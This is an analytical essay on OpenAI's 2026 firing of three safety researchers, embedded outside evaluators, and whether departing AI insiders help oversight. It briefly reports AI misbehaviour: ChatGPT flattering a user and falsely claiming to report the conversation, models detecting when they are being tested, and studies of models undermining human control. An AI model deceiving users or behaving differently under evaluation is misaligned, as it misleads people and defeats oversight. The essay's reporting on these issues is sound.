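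Korbak dealt with outsiders as part of his job. When OpenAI let METR investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, it made him the main technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the AI agents' logs, and Korbak said he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

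### The leak investigation

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made the model more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

The security team called in several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the three researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

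Employees can't easily refuse to unlock a phone during a leak investigation, because refusing may look like guilt. But a personal phone may hold messages to a lawyer, journalist or regulator. Colleagues who heard about the request could reasonably become more careful about contacting any of these people, whatever the investigators were looking for.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said on the day of the dismissals that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. On 9 October its research leaders added that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" going beyond what the three had described in public. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company also said they had broken its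 policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

The research leaders denied that the three were fired for raising concerns. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said that critical debates about safety happened every day at OpenAI and that the company was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the researchers that people must be able to monitor the most capable models.

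Some of the known facts support OpenAI. It had put Korbak, who wanted METR to see more, on the team that worked with METR. Balesni had argued for limits on new designs in front of the chief scientist, apparently without trouble at the time. The company also had good reason to take a leak about its model designs seriously. An employer that finds its staff sending disappearing messages to the suspected leaker on an unapproved app may stop trusting them, even if it can't prove what they wrote.

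### The researchers' account

The three say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled, and the reasons it gave them aloud differed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

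Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it. In September, she said, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

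On 8 October, the three published a joint letter to OpenAI's leaders in which they denied being the source of The Information's article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their dealings with outsiders with board members and senior executives. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything to The Information. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

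OpenAI has publicly accused the three of a serious breach without describing it, so they can't answer the accusation. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, but that doesn't explain why it hasn't told the three what the breach was. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't. A company that expects a lawsuit may put as little as possible in writing, so OpenAI's silence is not strong evidence that it has no specific concerns.

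### What would settle the dispute

Neither side appears to dispute that there was a leak investigation, that the security team examined the phones, or that Signal contact with Greenblatt counted against at least some of the three. Other claims are less certain because each comes from only one side. The researchers are the source for what OpenAI's managers said in the final meetings and for whether the company had authorised Balesni's conversation with Greenblatt. OpenAI is the only source for the larger breach of trust it alleges. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, and OpenAI hasn't publicly said that it was one of the three.

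Wiblin thought the reasons OpenAI gave the three researchers were weak. He suspected a pretext because the reasons differed even though the meetings took place at the same hour. He may be right, but a single leak investigation could easily find a different offence for each person it examined. Companies may also dismiss people simultaneously to stop them from warning each other or copying files.

Even if the three broke a rule, OpenAI may have dismissed them because they were outspoken. To find out whether they broke one, an outsider would need OpenAI's written policy on messaging apps as it stood that summer, any record of Balesni's authorisation, and the log of who opened the executive's email. The investigators' report would show what else the investigators found. Some of the Signal messages may no longer exist, which would make it harder for whichever side is telling the truth to prove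 it.

The best evidence of OpenAI's motive would be how it treated other staff who did the same thing. Its security team questioned more people than the company is known to have fired. If some of them had also used Signal to write to outsiders about their work and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. Its account would be much more believable if it had fired an engineer for the same conduct who had no record of criticizing the company. A lawsuit could reveal some of this evidence, whether or not any whistleblower statute protects the three researchers.

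### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, The Information reported that it had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike's safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said, in an account collected in thezvi's June 2024 blog post *OpenAI #8*, that he had shared a safety and security document with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive.

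Balesni describes doing much the same thing two years later. OpenAI may use its secrecy rules against safety researchers who talk to outsiders. Or safety researchers, who often come from universities and nonprofits where people share drafts freely, may tend to trust their own judgment about what is secret more than their employer does. Politics may also help explain the earlier case, because Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had reportedly played a key role in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive a few months earlier.

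### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

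The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and wrote that OpenAI had fired them for sharing information with an outside safety group, so they had largely decided the motive before OpenAI replied. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and the answer could still be useful evidence.

They also cited a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August. If the report is accurate, the two employees raised their concerns internally, as companies recommend, and Congress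 learned of the warnings from the newspaper.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an answer to the October letter. Individual members of Congress can't compel one, but House committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will control them from January 2027. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may obtain internal records sooner. In November the state sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, and he accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit may show how OpenAI handled warnings from its staff, even if it doesn't address the dismissals.

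### Evaluators who work inside the company

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators. Koch recalls Altman saying on 12 September that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work with its internal systems as "embedded assessors". OpenAI had kept the idea, but it offered much less than employee-like access.

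Outside evaluators already worked under restrictions similar to those on staff. METR (2026) disclosed in June that it had tested the model GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers on the Hugging Face investigation got six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered far worse than a person's.

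In October, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot in which its staff and Redwood's assessed OpenAI's safety systems. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI made the redactions to protect confidential information, to avoid embarrassment, or both.

The November agreements go further in some ways. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether its models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain publicly how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

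Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. It isn't taking payment, though OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that the organisation's access isn't comparable to an employee's.

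METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, a narrower subject than it had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She was speaking to NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio also published as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI answered that nobody had yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

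Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, is broader. It includes office space and internal tools, and Anthropic told its employees they should share information with METR. But Anthropic excluded some categories of information, including model architectures, because it thought they were likely to leak. The leak at OpenAI also concerned architecture, so Anthropic shares some of OpenAI's worry even though it offers much more access.

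### How much staff speech the evaluators can replace

Suppose Ruth works at OpenAI while Apollo's team is there, and she wants to tell them that the company cut a safety test from six weeks to nine days. If OpenAI hasn't approved her in advance, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her, which would identify her to OpenAI. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, but that request would also identify her.

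If Ruth is on the list, she can talk, but Apollo can't publish what she says on her word alone. Either OpenAI must formally confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently, perhaps from the test logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. For a factual claim like hers, this could work better than a leak, because readers would get a finding that someone had checked, and Ruth wouldn't have to put her name to it or give a journalist confidential documents.

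Apollo might still have to leave the matter alone, because its agreement covers whether models undermine human control, while Ruth's test might have measured knowledge of biological weapons. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Many of the problems staff might want to warn people about are failures to follow them.

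The evaluators are an even poorer substitute when Ruth wants to express an opinion. If she thinks OpenAI shouldn't train its next model, there is nothing for Apollo to verify or OpenAI to confirm. Brundage's policy advice and Coxon's attack on OpenAI and Anthropic were opinions too, and no evaluator could have published them for them. The evaluators are also limited in when they can publish. If Transluce finds a danger in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can tell the board's committee but not the public.

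The evaluators also need staff to talk to them. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Their help matters more when there are too many logs for people to read. An engineer who tells METR which week of a training run looked strange could save it months of searching. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but their fear would be understandable, since OpenAI had fired its contact with METR without publicly explaining what he did wrong.

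Korbak wanted companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* now includes a protocol for employee discussions. The approved list gives staff less freedom than Korbak thought he had in August, but staff on the list have less need to guess which conversations might get them fired.

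## What leavers gained and lost, and the case for staying

OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang, but most of the researchers who now criticise AI companies from outside chose to leave. They lost access to new models and influence over their company's decisions, and some lost a lot of money. Whether leaving was worthwhile depends on what they did afterwards and how much of it they could have done as employees.

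### Hinton's lectures and Kokotajlo's forecasts

After Hinton announced he was leaving Google, he said he was getting a new request to talk every two minutes. Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to share his views with Senator Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House. In November 2025 he appeared with Sanders at Georgetown University. According to the McCourt School of Public Policy (2025), he warned there that once AI is as smart as people, workers who lose their jobs to it won't be able to move into new ones, because AI will do those too.

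Sanders also organised a private briefing for members of Congress on 16 September 2026. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) listed the speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Hinton said lawmakers had "maybe a year" to put safeguards in place. Sanders said afterwards that he sensed growing urgency in Congress, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. But NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reported that AI regulation was still stalled in the Senate. Hinton clearly has lawmakers' attention, but these reports don't show that he has affected the law.

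A Google employee could probably have given most of Hinton's lectures. In 2024 Hinton also endorsed a Californian AI safety bill that Google opposed and the governor later vetoed. That would have been more awkward for an employee, but not impossible, since more than 100 current and former staff of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill.

Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and in April 2025 published *AI 2027* with four co-authors. *AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research and has a superintelligent system by the end of 2027. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese competitor and the AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other, the company slows down and people keep control. A month after publication, the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had read it. Few forecasts reach anyone so powerful,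 but nothing suggests this one changed US policy, and the Trump administration has continued to leave the industry largely alone.

Kokotajlo had to be outside OpenAI to write *AI 2027*, since it's hard to imagine OpenAI approving a story in which a company much like itself loses control of its AI. But he might not have needed to work there first, because he had published a similar year-by-year forecast in 2021, before he joined. He has revised his forecast in public. His own median estimate was 2028 when the story came out, and by late 2025 he was giving a date around 2030.

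### Testimony, investigations and court filings

William Saunders, who had worked on Sutskever and Leike's safety team, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, seven months after resigning from OpenAI. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him and hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is the most concrete disclosure any leaver has made, and an employee who made it on television would have risked their job. Josh Hawley, then the subcommittee's senior Republican, later co-sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects reports of such weaknesses. The resemblance suggests that Saunders had some influence but doesn't prove it.

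Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, left in late 2024 and now writes a newsletter. In 2025 he obtained the transcript of a three-week conversation in which ChatGPT convinced a Canadian man, Allan Brooks, that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Adler applied OpenAI's published tests for flattery to 200 of the chatbot's messages and found that more than 85% showed unwavering agreement. He also showed that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI. An employee could have done the same analysis with far better data, but might never have got permission to publish it.

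In October 2025 Adler urged readers of The New York Times not to trust OpenAI's assurances about users' mental health without evidence. OpenAI had released some figures on users in crisis the day before, so his essay can't have prompted the release. Lawsuits and press coverage are a more obvious explanation.

Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to campaign for independent audits of frontier AI companies. Later that year OpenAI backed an independent auditing bill in California "at the 11th hour", Curi reported. Brundage may deserve some of the credit, but researchers who still worked at OpenAI told Curi they had helped to change its attitude to regulation. The company also had its own reasons to shape a law it expected to pass.

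In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, which no current employee could realistically have done. The judge refused the brief, so it had no visible effect on the case. That month, former staff also signed a public letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. In May, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general, but it didn't mention former employees. The former employees may have helped persuade the attorneys general, who had the power to block the restructuring, but those officials had other critics to listen to as well.

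### Coxon's month after Anthropic

The effects of Coxon's resignation are the hardest to judge, because so much else was happening. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that, only days after his posts, Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down. But more than 1,100 AI company staff had asked for something similar in July, and the reports on the Hugging Face attack had come out in August, so he may have affected the timing of their agreement more than their opinions.

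The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the insider's posts with uniting three senators behind one bill, which "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills" had failed to do. This seems to overstate the effect of one resignation, because Congress was already drafting several AI bills that year.

On 5 October 2026 Coxon testified to the New York City Council, along with Turner and Kokotajlo. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he said. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, the council was considering a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems. Coxon thought one might help in the short term, but wanted development of the most capable models to slow down.

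Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified too. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked them how likely a catastrophe was, and none gave a number. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Coxon said that on the current path, humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI.

Much of this contrast came from the witnesses' roles. Dwyer was speaking for OpenAI, and anything she said could have ended up in a lawsuit. Hubinger worked for Anthropic but was speaking for himself when he put the risk of extinction above 10%. So employees speaking for themselves can sometimes give the public a risk estimate that their company's official witness won't.

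### The costs of leaving

The financial cost depends on when people leave. Coxon resigned two months before his first Anthropic equity would have vested. Mills notes that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably kept their vested stock.

Leaving can also mean a lower salary. Suppose Ruth earns $400,000 a year and a nonprofit offers her $160,000. Over five years she would give up $1.2 million, not counting any new equity her company would have granted her. Researchers who move to a competitor, as Carlini did, can avoid this cost, but they still have an employer to worry about when they speak publicly.

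Leavers also lose access to unreleased systems. Brundage expected this, but in 2024 he didn't think there was a large gap between what AI companies had and what the public could use. The loss is greater for anyone who leaves now, because OpenAI has models it uses only internally. Coxon could tell Mills that models now regularly detect when someone is testing them, and described this as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". In a year he will have to rely on published reports to know whether that is still true. When Kokotajlo testified in New York, he had left OpenAI about two and a half years earlier and had no first-hand knowledge of its current models.

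What leavers saw at work stays confidential. When they argue from public information, readers can't tell which claims draw on something they saw and which are guesses any well-informed outsider might make.

Leavers also give up their say in company decisions, and some have more influence to lose than others. Brundage had been advising OpenAI's board and was sad to lose some of his opportunities to have an impact. Kokotajlo probably had less to lose. He told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized", and that the removal of three safety-minded board members in November 2023 had "sort of sealed the deal".

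### The case for staying

Brundage left to do policy research, which he thought was often better done outside AI companies, though he thought this was less often true of safety and security work. In his January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a fuller case for staying.

Shlegeris imagined a careless company in a hurry, where only ten employees take seriously the danger that AI will turn against people. He wrote that having ten such employees is much better than having none. They have little influence, so their safety measures must use few resources and hardly bother anyone else, which makes it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Within those limits, they can gather evidence of the danger, make it harder for an AI to escape, and try to make future models more trustworthy. Many more people who worry about the danger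 will be working outside the company. They can develop techniques for the ten to use, but someone inside has to install them.

Ruth's job shows why this might be right. When her company cut a test from six weeks to nine days, she could still decide what to measure in those nine days. If she had found something alarming, she could have told the launch team that afternoon. Once she resigns, she'll learn about the next rushed test only after the model is out, if at all. Her newspaper essay might lead to a better law in two years, but that would be too late to fix a model the company releases next week.

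Some of the people who replied to Shlegeris had worked at AI companies, and several thought he was too optimistic. He had sometimes imagined the ten getting 3% of the company's computing power. One critic, drawing on experience at Google, estimated perhaps 0.3%, because ten people are only 1% of a thousand researchers and the company would value their work less than its other projects. That might still be enough for useful research. The critic's main objection was that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work.

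Others described how a company could make the ten ineffective. It could keep them from learning what other teams were doing, give its most sensitive project to a small trusted group, or stop the ten from publishing any evidence of danger they found. It could also decide that people who worry about AI turning against humans cause trouble, and stop hiring them. OpenAI's dismissals of 2026 make this last possibility easier to believe, whatever the company's reasons were.

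A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion said that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant factor in their decision to leave, while bad safety policies had not. Richard Ngo, a governance researcher, gave a similar reason when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he wrote that the events of the previous year had made it "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world". Shlegeris's plan can work at a company that doesn't care much about safety, as long as the company leaves the ten people alone, but it works much less well if the leaders might use the group's research to reassure the public and then ignore it.

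According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon told his bosses at Anthropic about his concerns and considered moving to a safety job there instead of leaving. He decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Kokotajlo, whom he met before resigning, told him that leaving was right.

Shlegeris's argument wouldn't have given Coxon much reason to stay. It is strongest at companies with very few safety staff, and one reply in the discussion made an exception for Anthropic, where so many people already want to add safety measures that one more makes relatively little difference. Coxon also objected on moral grounds, and evidence that he could do some good at Anthropic wouldn't have fully answered that objection, because someone who thinks a project is wrong can refuse to take part even if it will go slightly worse without them.

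### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People in an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or object, which he called voice. Exit can strengthen voice, because managers take an objection more seriously when they fear losing the person who makes it. It can also weaken voice, because the people who care most are often the first to leave, and they would have objected most loudly.

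The first effect seems clear at AI companies. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Wiblin thinks criticism works partly because companies fear that staff will decide "they're the bad guys" and that hiring will get harder. On this view, each public resignation helps the objectors who stay by reminding managers that they could leave too. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The complaint may exaggerate the researchers' power, but it suggests that people outside the company had noticed it.

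OpenAI in 2024 is a better example of the second. After Sutskever and Leike resigned, the company dissolved the Superalignment team they had led. In his farewell, Leike urged the remaining staff to change the company's culture, writing "I am counting on you" (Fortune, 2024). By August, Kokotajlo estimated that only 16 of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there. Brundage left two months later. Obsolete's *End of an Era* called him one of the last of OpenAI's old guard in safety and governance.

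Suppose Ruth's company needs nine of its twelve specialists to launch a model, and five of them refuse to work on the launch until it restores the six-week test. Only seven are left, so the company can't launch without restoring the test. Now suppose three of the five had resigned over an earlier launch, and the company had replaced them with people who don't mind short tests. The other two can still refuse, but ten specialists are willing to work and the launch goes ahead. The earlier resignations may have been admirable and may have embarrassed the company, but they also made the next launch easier.

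Hirschman also discussed organisations that can harm people even after they leave. Someone who gives up a bad brand of car no longer has to drive one, but Coxon is in as much danger from Anthropic's AI as he was before he resigned. This gives people a reason to stay and limit the damage, and the reason gets stronger as the organisation gets worse. Hirschman saw that this could trap people, because the organisation would never get bad enough for them to leave. He had in mind US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues got used to their objections and began to ignore them.

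Hirschman described a noisier kind of exit for such cases, in which people resign in protest and then fight the organisation from outside. Coxon's resignation fits this, but most probably don't. One person in the discussion of Shlegeris's essay had talked to many people who left AI companies over the companies' lack of caution, and wrote that most hadn't directly criticised their employers afterwards. People who leave quietly give up their voice inside the company and don't challenge it from outside. That may still be the right decision for their own research or peace of mind, but it puts little pressure on the company.

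### Are former insiders more credible?

People who leave an AI company are no longer paid by it, which removes the most obvious reason to distrust what they say about AI. But leaving can also create new reasons. Kokotajlo and Brundage both run nonprofits that depend on donors, who might lose interest if AI seemed less dangerous. This doesn't mean that either of them slants his conclusions. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, which someone who only wanted attention would have avoided.

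Public attention can also give leavers an interest in standing by their warnings. Coxon was a little-known engineer before his posts, as KSAT noted, and within a month he had become a leading voice for regulation. Someone in that position may find it hard to say later that they were too pessimistic. A grievance can have a similar effect, and Korbak, Balesni and Wang have good reason to be angry with OpenAI, whether or not they are right about why it fired them.

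Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for violations they report. This would make up for some of what people lose by speaking, but it would also let a company's lawyers tell a jury that the witness is testifying for the money.

These interests matter less when outsiders can check the claim. Saunders described weak security that he had seen, and an investigator could have asked OpenAI for its access logs. Coxon's estimate that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI is a prediction, and his job gave him only part of what he would need to make it. Hubinger had at least as much access to Anthropic's models and chose to keep working there. Both men are insiders, so a listener can't use that fact to decide which of them has judged the danger better.

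The word "whistleblower" can blur this difference. Menin said in a statement that "whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). This gives whistleblowers too much credit, because academics had published the main arguments years earlier. Reporters often call Coxon a whistleblower, but he hasn't revealed secret misconduct and told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety. People who expect hidden evidence from him may therefore give his opinions more weight than the same opinions from a professor.

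Dismissing a warning because nothing has gone wrong yet would also be a mistake. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to insiders who raise problems early, but said that AI safety arguments had begun to feel "a bit tedious" when the harms so far had been funnier than terrifying. That was a fair description of 2024, but it is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face.

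### Whether the warnings are marketing

Coxon anticipated the suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to advertise AI. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

As an accusation about his motives, the charge is weak, since he gave up his Anthropic equity and attacked both of his former employers.

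The charge is harder to dismiss if it is about the effects of his posts, because even a sincere warning can work as an advertisement. But Anthropic's sales were already growing very quickly, so it would be hard to tell whether the posts brought it any customers or investors.

Advertisers also don't usually ask the government to restrict their product. Coxon wants a slowdown in developing the most capable models, which could cost both of his former employers a lot of revenue. A slowdown might also protect today's leading companies, including OpenAI, from new competitors, and Coxon might benefit because he still holds some OpenAI equity. But that would be a very roundabout way for him to make money, and he could have made more by staying at Anthropic for another two months.
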